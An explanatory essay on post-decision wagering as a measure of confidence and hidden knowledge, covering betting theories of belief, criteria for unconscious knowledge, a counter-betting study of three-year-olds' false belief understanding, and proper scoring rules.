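# Betting as a measure of confidence and hidden knowledge

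## What a bet shows about belief

Researchers can measure how sure people are of an answer by having them bet on it. In a typical experiment, a subject answers a question and then stakes an amount on the answer, winning that amount if the answer is right and usually losing it if the answer is wrong. Psychologists call this procedure post-decision wagering and have used it with adults, young children, monkeys and chimpanzees. Researchers have lately tried versions of it on language models, the systems behind chatbots. The more a subject stakes, the more confident they presumably are. Some researchers also look for answers that are better than the stakes on them would suggest, as a sign that the subject knows something without being aware of it.

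### Why not simply ask

Psychologists have asked people how sure they are since the discipline began, and they noticed early that the answers are hard to compare. Guggenmos and Wyart (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, quote the old observation that some people are "nearly always quite or fairly confident, while others are seldom confident". Two people who both call themselves fairly sure may mean 60% and 90%. A seven-point scale has the same problem, as Dienes and Seth (2009) point out in *Gambling on the unconscious*, because each person decides what a 5 means. Even "guessing" covers a range of feelings in everyday speech. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, argues that a bet avoids this problem because the subject only needs to understand how to place one.

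People also keep weak knowledge to themselves. In the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that followed hidden rules, an "artificial grammar". They could then judge whether new strings obeyed the rules, typically getting about 65% right where chance was 50%, but they could not say what the rules were. Dienes, in *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*, explains why this is weak evidence that their knowledge was unconscious. People may leave out whatever they are not certain of, or may have forgotten it by the time they are asked. They may also think the experimenter wants to hear about rules when they actually went by resemblance to the strings they remembered. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, add that people differ in how much they must perceive before they report it, and that one person's standard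 can shift within a session. A prize gives people a reason to use even a faint hunch.

Some subjects can't say how confident they are, so researchers have to use bets. A three-year-old may not understand "fairly sure", which is why Ruffman and colleagues had children put counters on their answers, and an ape has no words for it. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) hid a grape under one of two upturned cups, sometimes in the animal's view and sometimes behind a screen. Once the chimpanzee had chosen a cup, they offered it half a grape instead. A chimpanzee that kept its cup was in effect staking a certain half grape on its choice. The nine chimpanzees took the half grape on about 53% of trials when they had to guess, and on about 11% when they had watched the hiding. The screen might have made them less willing to keep their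 choice, so a second experiment used it every time and varied only the number of cups. The animals gave up their choice on about 37% of trials with two cups and on roughly one in ten with a single cup, which had to contain the grape.

### Confidence, calibration and type 2 sensitivity

Confidence, in what follows, means the probability that a subject gives to its own answer being right. It can be good or bad in two separate respects. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a well-calibrated person holds at 70%, about 70% are right. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster, whose 60% forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days in question. Type 2 sensitivity is how well a subject's ratings or stakes separate its right answers from its wrong ones. ("Type 1" sensitivity is the ability to tell things in the world apart, such as a grammatical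 string from an ungrammatical one.)

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right.

| | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | Average confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 90% | 80% | 86% | 60% |

Anna's calibration is perfect, but her type 2 sensitivity is zero. She knows how well she did overall but can't tell which of her answers are more likely to be wrong. Ben is badly overconfident, but he is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, so anyone who learned how his confidence relates to his accuracy could identify all his errors. His figures follow an example in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014).

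If Anna and Ben must each stake either one or two counters on every answer, Ben's stakes will show his sensitivity only if his betting criterion, the level of confidence above which he is willing to stake two, is between 80% and 90%. If it is 70%, he stakes two counters on everything, and his record looks no more discerning than Anna's. A two-counter stake also can't be used to measure calibration, because it doesn't give the experimenter a probability to compare with the share of right answers. A bet can provide that probability only if the subject sets the terms.

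### Belief as a betting rate

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out how to measure belief through betting in the late 1920s. Ramsey first considered whether the degree of a belief might be the intensity of a feeling of conviction, but rejected this because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with hardly any feeling. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies says that when he cuts a slice of bread, he is quite sure it will not poison him but feels nothing in particular about it. Ramsey instead took the degree of a belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. The old way of finding that out was to propose a bet and see the lowest odds the person would take. He thought ordinary actions could be bets too, since someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

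De Finetti turned the idea into a definition. Take a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. To someone who believes in rain to degree p, the ticket is worth on average

p × £1 + (1 − p) × £0 = £p.

If a ticket pays £1 when it rains, a person who is equally willing to buy or sell it at 80 pence believes in rain to degree 0.8. The buyer risks 80 pence to gain 20 pence, which is odds of four to one. In general, a degree of belief p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p.

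The method needs a safeguard against haggling. A subject who knows he will be the buyer gains by naming a price below his real opinion, p, and one who knows he will be the seller gains by naming a price above it. In Gillies's version, the subject therefore names his price, q, before the psychologist decides whether he will buy or sell. His average gain is p − q as a buyer and q − p as a seller. Any price other than p makes one of these negative, so only p protects him from an average loss in both roles. De Finetti had his students name such prices for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew more about football than anyone else there, nearly always did best.

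Ramsey called the method "fundamentally sound", but he did not think it exact. An extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one, so two people with the same opinion may bet differently. Small sums reduce this distortion, but Ramsey observed that people may not bother to think about trifles. He also saw that some people are eager to bet and others reluctant, whatever they believe about the event. He compared the problem to "separating two different co-operating forces", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses this remark against later theories that derive belief from preference. Ramsey's solution was to replace money with utility, a measure of how much the person values each outcome. Gillies considers that measure practically unobtainable and prefers sums small enough to do the subject no harm but large enough to make him think. Experimenters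 who pay in pounds, sweets or stickers have in effect followed Gillies, so Ramsey's reservations apply to their results.

### What the size of a stake reveals

Most experiments on wagering reverse de Finetti's arrangement. The experimenter fixes the odds, and the subject chooses how much to stake. The commonest terms are even odds, under which a winning bet gains exactly what a losing bet of the same size would lose. Let the subject stake s on an answer that she believes right with probability p. She expects to gain s with probability p and to lose s with probability 1 − p, so her expected gain is

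ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1).

The bracket does not contain s. If p is above one half, the bracket is positive and every further counter adds to the expected gain; if p is below one half, every further counter takes something away. With a limit of ten counters the figures come out like this:

| Confidence | Expected gain from 1 counter | Expected gain from 10 counters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
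| 51% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 9.80 |

Someone who wants only to maximize their average gain will stake all ten counters whether they are 51% or 99% confident. The experimenter can therefore learn only whether that person's confidence is above or below 50%. At exactly 50%, every stake has the same expected gain, so expected gain alone can't explain even a low stake on a pure guess. With three possible answers, a subject who is 40% confident in her best answer knows more than a guesser, who would be right a third of the time, but she still maximizes her average gain by staking as little as the rules allow.

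Stake size can reveal degrees of confidence only if people do not bet to maximise their average gain, and there is evidence that they do not. Dienes and Seth cite an experiment in which Shields, Smith and colleagues let people stake one, two or three tokens at even odds. A bettor who maximised her average gain would stake three whenever she had any confidence and choose an amount at random when she had none, so her answers would be equally accurate at one token and at two. But people were more accurate when they staked two tokens than when they staked one, so the middle stake did express intermediate confidence.

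Stakes that vary with confidence are convenient for the experimenter, but they also reflect whatever keeps people from staking the maximum when they are 60% confident. This may be a rule of thumb that stakes should match confidence, or loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Two people with the same confidence may be influenced by it to different degrees. For this reason, the philosopher D. H. Mellor argued that strength of belief shows in the odds a person will accept, not in the amount the person stakes. Experimenters can also use other payment rules that make a graded response the most profitable one.

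### Four states behind a wrong answer

Subjects in very different conditions can give a wrong answer. For example, someone might point to the right-hand box when the coin is in the left-hand one.

A person who picks the wrong box may have no knowledge because she saw nothing and guessed. Or she may have knowledge that she holds with low confidence. Perhaps she glimpsed a hand moving left, but a friend told her "right", and she now gives the left-hand box a 40% chance. If she has to give one answer, she picks the right-hand box, and her answer doesn't reflect the glimpse. She may put a few counters on the left-hand box if she can spread ten over the two.

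It is also possible that she has knowledge of where the coin is that she cannot report and that neither her answer nor her confidence reflects. Evidence for this has to come from some other response. In an experiment that Dienes describes, Riccardo Pedersini recorded skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people looked at letter strings before classifying them. Conductance was higher before wrong answers than before right ones, even when the subjects believed they were guessing. A bet does not detect such knowledge directly, since someone who has it may bet heavily on the wrong box. The conflict between the bet and the other response suggests the hidden knowledge.

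Finally, she may know where the coin is and conceal what she knows. A bet can reveal this if she cares more about winning than about deceiving, since she will not want to put much on an answer she knows is false. If she cares more about deceiving, she can bet on the false answer as easily as she can state it.

A low stake on the right-hand box could therefore reflect a guess, a weak opinion or a lie. It is also hard to tell whether people cannot report something or merely do not. Persaud recalls a patient with amnesia whom the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède had pricked with a pin hidden in his hand. Afterwards she pulled her hand away whenever she saw him, but denied remembering the pinprick. When he kept asking why, she finally replied that one never knows who might be holding a pin.

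### Two criteria for unconscious knowledge

Researchers who look for knowledge without awareness mostly use two tests that Zoltán Dienes and colleagues set out in 1995. Both work with spoken confidence as well as stakes.

Under the guessing criterion, a subject has unconscious knowledge if her accuracy is above chance on the trials she calls guesses. Suppose she judges 200 letter strings and says "guess" on 80 of them. She would get about 40 of those right by chance, but she gets 52, or 65%. Someone tossing a coin would score that high only about once in 200 attempts. On the other 120 trials she says "sure" and gets 96 right, or 80%. She therefore has some conscious knowledge and, by this criterion, some unconscious knowledge too. Dienes considers this mixture typical.

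Under the zero-correlation criterion, good accuracy is a sign of unconscious knowledge when a subject's stakes or ratings are unrelated to it. Suppose a subject gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and stakes high on 35 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, which is half of each. The difference between the two proportions, a simple measure of type 2 sensitivity, is zero, so by this measure she cannot tell which of her answers are right. If she had staked high on 56 of the right answers (80%) and 9 of the wrong ones (30%), the difference would have been 50 percentage points, and the experimenter would have concluded that she can tell when she knows the answer.

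The guessing criterion depends on what the subject means by a guess. If she uses the word for anything below 60%, her above-chance guesses may contain only weak knowledge of which she is well aware. Experimenters therefore tell subjects that "guess" means they might as well have flipped a coin. There is some evidence that guesses defined this way differ from other responses. Dienes and colleagues had people classify strings while producing random numbers, which occupies working memory. Accuracy fell on the trials where people had some confidence but not on the trials they called guesses. But confidence reports contain error, so an experimenter who sorts trials by them afterwards will count as guesses some trials on which the subject felt surer than she said. Dienes addresses this problem in *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?*

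A loose use of "guess" does less harm to the zero-correlation criterion. A subject who says it too readily will still say it more often when she is wrong, provided she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. The criterion can mislead when a subject is aware of some or all of what she knows but her confidence ratings are unrelated to her accuracy. Dienes gives the case of someone whose conscious and unconscious knowledge are equally accurate. She says "sure" when she uses the first and "guess" when she uses the second, so her ratings show no relation to accuracy. Bets at even odds provide a plainer case. Suppose a subject is 60% sure of some answers and 95% sure of others, is right about both figures, and wants only to win as much as possible. She will stake the maximum on every answer, so her stakes will be unrelated to her accuracy, and someone applying the criterion carelessly would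 conclude that she is unaware of what she knows.

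## How Ruffman and colleagues tested what children know

Some three-year-olds look towards the place where a mistaken person will go, but name a different place when an adult asks them where the person will go. In *Does eye gaze indicate implicit knowledge of false belief?*, Ruffman, Garnham and colleagues (2001) had children bet counters to find out whether such children are unaware of the knowledge behind their looks or only unsure of it.

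### The false belief task

Psychologists use the false belief task to test whether a child understands that someone else can be wrong. In the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts away a bar of chocolate and leaves, and someone moves it while he is gone. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for it. The correct answer is the old place, because Maxi doesn't know the chocolate was moved. Perner and Dienes (2002) explain in *Developmental aspects of consciousness* that to answer correctly, the child must understand that Maxi's view of where the chocolate is differs from her own.

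Children typically begin to answer correctly at about four. In *The Development of Implicit Theory of Mind*, Hannes Rakoczy notes that they start to pass a set of such tasks at around the same age, although the tasks look quite different. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to think about what others believe and want.) Younger children usually say Maxi will go where the chocolate really is. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies, partly because some experimenters had found conditions in which three-year-olds did better. In the early experiments, though, the younger children's errors were systematic. Children with no idea where Maxi would go would pick each of the two places about half the time, so children who regularly pick the wrong one have an opinion and may be sure of it.

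### Looking one way and answering another

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner recorded where children looked as well as what they said. In their story, a character put an object in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other box while he was away. As they waited for him to return, some children looked to the empty box but said he would go to the full one. Children began to look to the correct box at about 2 years 11 months, before they began to answer correctly.

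Clements and Perner took the looks as evidence of an implicit understanding of belief. Rakoczy roughly defines explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can use flexibly in reasoning, planning and speech, and implicit knowledge as knowledge that falls short of this in some way. A child whose understanding guides only where she looks would have implicit knowledge by this definition.

Perner and Dienes discuss a similar pattern in adults with blindsight. These patients say they see nothing in one part of their visual field, yet can point fairly accurately at things there while feeling that they are only guessing. Their denial is the main reason for calling the seeing unconscious. But a patient might be conscious of the information, not mention it because it seems unreliable, and then act on it "by mistake". Experimenters can question an adult about this at length, but they have much less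 evidence to work with when a three-year-old fails to mention the empty box.

### Unaware or merely unsure

Ruffman and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations. The children might know unconsciously that the character will go to the empty box, and this knowledge steers their eyes. Or they might know it consciously, but with low confidence. A girl who thinks there is a 40% chance that the character will go to the empty box will name the full one, but she may well glance at the empty one.

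Both explanations fit where the children looked and what they answered, so the experimenters needed a third response. A child who gives the empty box a 40% chance of being where the character appears might want to put a few counters on it, but a child who isn't aware of any reason to expect the character there has no reason to bet on it. So if the children were conscious of the knowledge behind their looks, they should have bet modestly on the answer they gave aloud.

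### Ten counters

Children aged three to five followed a false belief story, and the experimenters compared where the children looked with where they said the character would go. The children also bet on where he would go. According to Dienes and Seth, each child had ten counters to divide among the possible places. Persaud adds that the children exchanged counters for stickers at the end.

The experimenter learns more when a child divides her counters between the boxes than when she stakes them on a single answer. A child might stake little on the full box because she is unsure of the story or dislikes losing counters. If she puts four counters on the empty box, she evidently considers that place a real possibility.

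To bet in this way, children must notice their own doubts. Three-year-olds have some grasp of whether they know something. Perner and Dienes describe an experiment in which Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner showed some children what was in a box, told others, and gave the rest no information. Even the youngest could say whether they knew the contents, although they could not say how they knew. Noticing that they half-know something is a further step, and expressing this in counters is another.

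Ruffman and colleagues found that the children bet "very highly" on the place they had named. They concluded that the children were not aware of the knowledge that guided their eyes. The paper's abstract doesn't give the average bet, which matters because a child who puts nine counters on the full box and one on the empty box may be expressing the kind of slight doubt the experiment was meant to detect.

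### Why an unsure child might bet everything

A high bet does not by itself show that a child is sure. Suppose she believes with probability p that the character will go to the full box, and puts k of her ten counters there and the rest on the empty box. If every counter on the right place earns the same reward and the others earn nothing, the average number of counters that earn her something is

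kp + (10 − k)(1 − p) = 10(1 − p) + k(2p − 1).

The bracket 2p − 1 is the same as for a single bet at even odds, so the best policy is again to put everything on the likelier place:

| Counters on full box and empty box | Average reward if 60% sure of full box | Average reward if 90% sure of full box | Smallest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 2 |
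| 6 and 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

If the children in the study wanted only to win as many stickers as possible, their high bets were compatible with either explanation.

Yet an unsure child loses very little by hedging. The child who is 60% sure can move four counters to the empty box and give up only 0.8 of a counter on average, while guaranteeing herself at least four. The child who is 90% sure gives up an average of 3.2 counters with the same hedge. A cautious child therefore has more reason to spread her counters the less sure she is, so cautious children's bets could reveal how confident they are.

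Ruffman and colleagues included several conditions to test how children actually bet. They report that betting was a "sensitive measure of even small degrees of uncertainty". According to Dienes and Seth, the result shows that children's bets could follow objective probabilities, meaning the actual chances of each outcome. So children split their bets when the outcome was uncertain, even though they could have earned more on average by betting everything on the likelier place.

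The conclusion about false belief depends on these conditions, because otherwise the high bets might show only that young children like to put all their counters in one place. The argument is that children hedge when they are even slightly unsure, so they must have had no doubts about their answer to the false belief question, where they did not hedge. This is a good reply to the point about expected gain, because it relies on how children do bet and not on how they would bet to maximise their winnings.

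The comparison works only if the same children show both patterns. If bold children bet on the story and cautious ones took part in the other conditions, the difference in temperament could produce the whole result. Dienes similarly recommends relating confidence ratings to accuracy within each person, since personality may influence a single rating.

Conditions that make a child unsure what a character will do are also more convincing controls than games of chance, because the uncertainty is more like that in a false belief task. Suppose a child sees eight red marbles and two blue ones go into a bag, and bets on the colour that will come out. She could put eight counters on red and two on blue by copying those numbers, without feeling 80% sure of red. A false belief story has no such numbers, so a child who is torn between two ideas about Maxi has to notice her own hesitation before her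 bets can reflect it.

### Certainty about a different question

A child may also bet everything because she has understood the question differently. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, which compares a standard false belief task with an acted-out one, mentions the possibility that explicit understanding guides where children look, but the test question obscures it. The question may be too demanding for them, or it may mislead them about what the adult wants to know. A child might take "Where will he go for his chocolate?" to mean "Where does he have to go to get it?" She would then confidently name the box that holds the chocolate and put all ten counters on it. Hedging on other questions would not rule this out, because she may have understood those correctly.

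Nativists, who believe that even infants have the concept of belief, offer a related explanation. According to Rakoczy, they argue that three-year-olds fail the spoken task because it makes extra demands, particularly that children set aside what they themselves know about the chocolate, which they do not yet have the self-control to do. The bets are evidence against the simplest version of this view, that a child understands what Maxi believes but cannot put it into words, because she can place a counter without speaking. But she must still set aside her own knowledge when she bets, so a nativist can attribute a wrong bet to the same lack of self-control as a wrong answer.

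Rakoczy is more sympathetic to the view that early understanding differs in kind from later belief. A person can combine a belief with other beliefs and use it in planning. If a child's information about Maxi affects only where she looks, it isn't a belief, however accurate it is. Bets are useful evidence because they test whether the child can use the information for a purpose of her own, such as winning stickers. Ruffman and colleagues interpret their results as showing that she can't.

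An experiment by Garnham and Perner (2001) complicates these findings. Children moved a mat to the box where they expected the character to go. As Barone and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, Garnham and Perner scored each child's moves across a false belief story and a true belief story, in which the character knew where the object was. More children moved the mat correctly in both stories than moved it to the wrong box in both, although their spoken answers did not show the same understanding. Some children therefore seem to have acted on knowledge that they could not put into words. However, 24 of the 47 children moved the mat to the box containing the object in both stories.

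*Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* distinguishes implicit knowledge that can guide intentional action from implicit knowledge that cannot. Children's bets with the counters suggest that their implicit knowledge of false belief can't guide such action, but the results with the mats suggest that it sometimes can. The results may differ because, according to Persaud, the children in the betting study made a spoken prediction before they bet. A child who has just told an adult that Maxi will go to the full box may bet her counters on that answer because she has committed herself to it. Experimenters could check this by having some children bet without answering first.

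### From implicit knowledge to hesitant understanding

Ruffman and colleagues argued that children go through periods of implicit knowledge and of explicit understanding with low confidence before they fully understand false belief. The most natural reading is that a child first looks to the right place while confidently naming the wrong one. Later she becomes aware that Maxi might go to the empty box but isn't sure, and eventually she gives the right answer with confidence.

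If this account is right, children who have only just begun to give the right answer should hedge their bets, while slightly younger children should put nearly everything on the wrong answer. A child's confidence would fall before it rose again, and her bets would be most cautious at about the time her answers improved. A researcher who recorded only the answers would miss this drop in confidence. The account concerns changes within individual children, so the most direct test would be to follow the same children for several months.

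### How well the gaze finding has held up

High bets on the full box are evidence of unconscious knowledge only if the children's gaze shows that they know, in some sense, that the character will go to the empty box.

Attempts to repeat the gaze finding have had mixed results, which depend a good deal on the children's age and the procedure. However, *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* reports that seven out of seven studies found correct anticipatory looking just before the third birthday. Clements and Perner first saw it at that age, which is close to the age of the youngest children who bet counters.

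Many of the failures come from eye-tracking studies in which younger children watch filmed scenes. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, reported that 25-month-olds correctly anticipated what an actor with a false belief would do. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds and could not reproduce earlier results with anticipatory looking. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 more, following the original materials as closely as possible and with two of the original researchers on the team. Only about half of the children looked to where the actor was about to reach, even when they could predict this without considering her beliefs. The failure is therefore a problem with the procedure and leaves open what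 the children understood, because if a film does not lead children to anticipate even a simple action, their looks can't show whether they understand a false belief.

Experiments with older children point to the same problem. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* reports a looking score for 45 four- and five-year-olds, where zero means that a child looked equally long at the right and the wrong door. Their average was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Most children that age can answer the spoken question, so it would be odd to conclude that they had no idea what the character believed. Schuwerk and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, found no link between where children first looked and what they answered. But only 13 of their 20 children answered, too few to detect any but a very strong link.

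Rakoczy also points out that children who do well on one spoken false belief task tend to do well on others, as one would expect if the tasks all tested the same ability. Several teams have looked for similar correlations among the implicit tasks and found no systematic ones. Where a child looks may therefore depend as much on features of the particular task as on a general understanding of belief.

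In the largest recent study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), many laboratories jointly began with the simpler question of whether people's looks distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who does not. The looks of 703 adults did, but those of 521 toddlers did not, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from a person's goal. The toddlers were 18 to 27 months old, so the result doesn't contradict the findings with children close to three, but it makes reliable looks of this kind less likely to appear much earlier.

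### Belief, or only ignorance

Even children who reliably look to the empty box may do so without understanding belief. They may assume that people who have not seen something do not know it, and that people who do not know will go to the wrong place. With two boxes, the wrong place is always the empty box, which is also where the character believes the object to be. A child using this rule would therefore look in the right direction even with no notion of a false belief.

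Garnham and Ruffman (2001), in *Doesn't see, doesn't know*, added a third box to separate the two possibilities. They told 32 children, aged from 2 years 11 months to 4 years, a story in which the character looked inside the middle box and then put the object in the left-hand one. While he was away, someone moved it to the right-hand box. The character had visited both of the boxes that were now empty. Children who thought only that he didn't know where the object was, or who associated him with places he had been, should have looked equally at the left-hand and middle boxes. Children who were sensitive to his belief should have looked clearly more at the left-hand box, and the results fitted this prediction.

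This is good evidence against the rule about seeing and knowing, though from a small group. It doesn't rule out a more sophisticated alternative that Rakoczy takes from the psychologists Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill. Children may keep track of where a person last registered an object and expect the person to go there. This would lead them to the left-hand box even if they didn't understand that the person represents the world in one way rather than another. Rakoczy illustrates the difference with Oedipus, who believes he ought to marry Jocasta but does not believe he ought to marry his mother, because he doesn't know that they are the same woman. An observer who tracked only which people Oedipus had registered could not make this distinction, because it depends on how he thinks of her. Experiments testing whether young children have this limit have produced conflicting results.

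Barone and colleagues repeated the mat experiment with 81 children, whose average age was 40 months, and added a condition in which the character simply did not know where the object was. As in the original experiment, the children's looks and actions differed according to whether the character's belief was true or false. But the children mostly did not distinguish a character with a false belief from an ignorant one. Their responses may therefore have reflected what the character had and had not seen, contrary to what Garnham and Ruffman concluded from the three-box experiment.

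If that is also true of the children who bet counters, they may have registered that Maxi missed the move without registering what he believed. In that case, their high bets would still suggest that they were unaware of what guided their eyes, but they would not have had unconscious knowledge of a false belief.

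## Choosing the payoff rule

Two people with the same confidence may bet differently because the experimenter pays them differently. Suppose Clara sees two circles of dots on a screen for less than a second, answers that the left one held more dots, and is 70% sure. Her next move depends on the payoff rule, which sets her possible responses and what each one earns. Of the five rules compared here, only two reward her for revealing that she is 70% sure.

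### Stakes and tokens

The simplest rule lets Clara stake a low or a high amount at even odds, say two counters or ten. Clara, like anyone more than 50% sure, wins more on average by staking ten, so the experimenter learns only that her confidence is above 50%.

Even that inference fails if she dislikes losing. If she gives a loss λ times the weight of an equal gain, a stake of s is worth

ps − λ(1 − p)s

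to her, which is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). When losses count double, this threshold is 67%, and Clara stakes ten counters. When they count two and a half times as much as gains, it is 71%, and she stakes two, although she is exactly as confident as before.

Alternatively, the experimenter gives Clara ten tokens to divide between the circles, as Ruffman and colleagues did with children, and pays her a cent for each token on the correct one. Economists call this a linear rule because the payment rises in proportion to the number of tokens on the correct circle. Clara again earns the most on average by putting every token on the circle she thinks is more likely, and if she does, the experimenter learns only which circle that is. He would learn more from a seven–three split, but he couldn't tell whether she was 70% confident and matching her tokens to her confidence or 90% confident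 and playing safe.

### The quadratic scoring rule

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which reporting one's true probability gives the highest expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, used a version in which a report of r earned 10 − 10(1 − r)² cents if the answer was right and 10 − 10r² cents if it was wrong. Their subjects never saw these formulas. They chose from a menu of payment pairs labelled with letters, and each pair corresponded to a probability:

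| Report | Cents if right | Cents if wrong | Average for someone 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 70% | 9.1 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Clara does best on average with the pair that corresponds to 70%. To see that this holds for any confidence p, measure the payments in units of 10 cents. The average payment is

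p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term contains the report, r. It is a penalty equal to the squared distance between r and the subject's actual belief, p, so it disappears when r = p. A risk-neutral subject, who cares only about her average payment, should therefore report exactly what she believes.

A cautious subject should not. If Clara reports 60% instead of 70%, she gives up 0.7 cents if she is right and gains 1.3 cents if she is wrong. That lowers her average slightly but makes her payment more predictable. Let w and l be her payments for a right and a wrong answer, and let u′ be the value she places on one more cent, which for a cautious person falls as the payment grows. At her best report, the benefit of going slightly higher equals the cost:

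p(1 − r)u′(w) = (1 − p)r u′(l), so r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(w)/u′(l).

If Clara reports more than 50%, w is larger than l, so the last fraction is below one and r must be lower than p. She won't go down to 50%, because the two payments are equal there and the fraction is one. If money is worth its square root to her, so that four times as much is only twice as good, she reports about 65%. If she instead thinks of the safe 7.5 cents as already hers and gives any shortfall double weight, she reports about 54%. The experimenter can't tell this 54% report from that of a risk-neutral person who is 54% sure.

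Paying a subject for her confidence reports can also weaken her reason to give her best answer, a problem that *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines in general terms. If Clara is paid only by the quadratic rule and can report any probability, she can name the circle she thinks less likely, report 30%, and still earn 7.9 cents on average. An extra payment for each correct answer would give her a reason to name the circle she thinks more likely.

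### The same prize either way

Caution affects the quadratic rule because Clara has to weigh payments of different sizes. In a no-loss gamble, there is only one prize. She can win 10 cents if her answer is right, or she can win 10 cents if a coin lands heads, and she loses nothing in either case. Suppose winning is worth u(10) to her and not winning is worth u(0). If the alternative to her answer is a lottery with chance q, the answer is better by

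[pu(10) + (1 − p)u(0)] − [qu(10) + (1 − q)u(0)] = (p − q)[u(10) − u(0)].

The last bracket is positive for anyone who prefers winning to not winning, however cautious they are. Clara's choice therefore depends only on whether p is greater than q. She bets on her answer rather than the coin, so the experimenter learns that her confidence is above 50%. If he had offered a lottery with a 75% chance of winning, she would have chosen it over betting on her answer.

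He could find Clara's confidence by offering her a hundred such lotteries, or he could ask for it directly. Her matching probability is the chance of winning at which she values a lottery as much as a bet on her own answer. Clara names this probability as a percentage, and then a computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the computer's number is lower than hers, she wins the prize if her answer is right. If it is higher, she plays a lottery with that percentage chance of winning.

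Suppose she names 50% although she is 70% sure. A draw of 30 leaves her with her own answer, and a draw of 90 gives her a 90% lottery, as if she had been truthful. But a draw of 60 gives her a 60% lottery when she could have kept her answer and had a 70% chance of winning. If she names 90% instead, a draw of 80 makes her keep her answer when she could have had an 80% lottery. No draw makes a false number better than the true one. Her number only decides which gamble she plays and doesn't change the chance that either gamble pays, so she can't improve the lottery by naming a higher number.

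Taking all possible draws together, her chance of winning is

rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

This again contains a squared penalty for departing from the truth, but the penalty now reduces her chance of winning a single prize. Clara has a 74.5% chance if she reports truthfully and a 72.5% chance if she reports either 50% or 90%.

Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, presents the same procedure as a list. Each row lets the subject choose between winning the prize if her answer is right and winning it with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. She only has to choose the option she prefers in each row, and the experimenter pays her for one row picked at random. The 50% row is the no-loss gamble with a coin.

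*Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) sets out some assumptions the rule still needs. Clara must treat her own 70% as equivalent to a lottery with a known 70% chance. If she dislikes unknown chances, she will name a lower number. She must also have no other financial stake in being right.

The quadratic rule can be adapted in the same way, so that the report determines the chance of winning a fixed prize. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed this in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). With quadratic payments, Clara's report of 70% would give her a 91% chance of the prize if she is right and a 51% chance if she is wrong. Subjects who want only the best overall chance of winning should then report truthfully, whatever their attitude to risk. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (2012), Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found evidence that people given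 a quadratic rule in this form report as if they were risk-neutral.

### What a wager can prove about awareness

Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, worked out when post-decision wagering can show whether someone was aware of a signal. In their model, bets are at even odds, and the subject's awareness is a number from 0 (sure there was no signal) to 1 (sure there was one), with one half meaning she has no idea. They proved that the procedure distinguishes one half from every other level if and only if the subject is rational, risk-neutral and unbiased.

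If she is not rational, a low stake may mean only that she hasn't worked out how to win the most. If she avoids losses, she stakes low both when she has no idea and when she has a moderately good idea. If losses count double for her, she stakes low whenever her awareness is between one third and two thirds. If she likes risk, she stakes high even on a pure guess. In this model, bias is an expectation about the signal she has formed from earlier trials. After several blank trials, she may feel that a signal is due and stake high on it without having perceived anything.

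Even an ideal subject has no reason to prefer the low stake on a pure guess, so the result is weaker than it may seem. Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris had already objected that always staking high earns as much as possible. Ferraioli and colleagues reply that staking high when aware and low when unaware earns just as much. That is true, but a rational subject could still choose to always stake high, and her bets would then tell the experimenter nothing about when she was aware.

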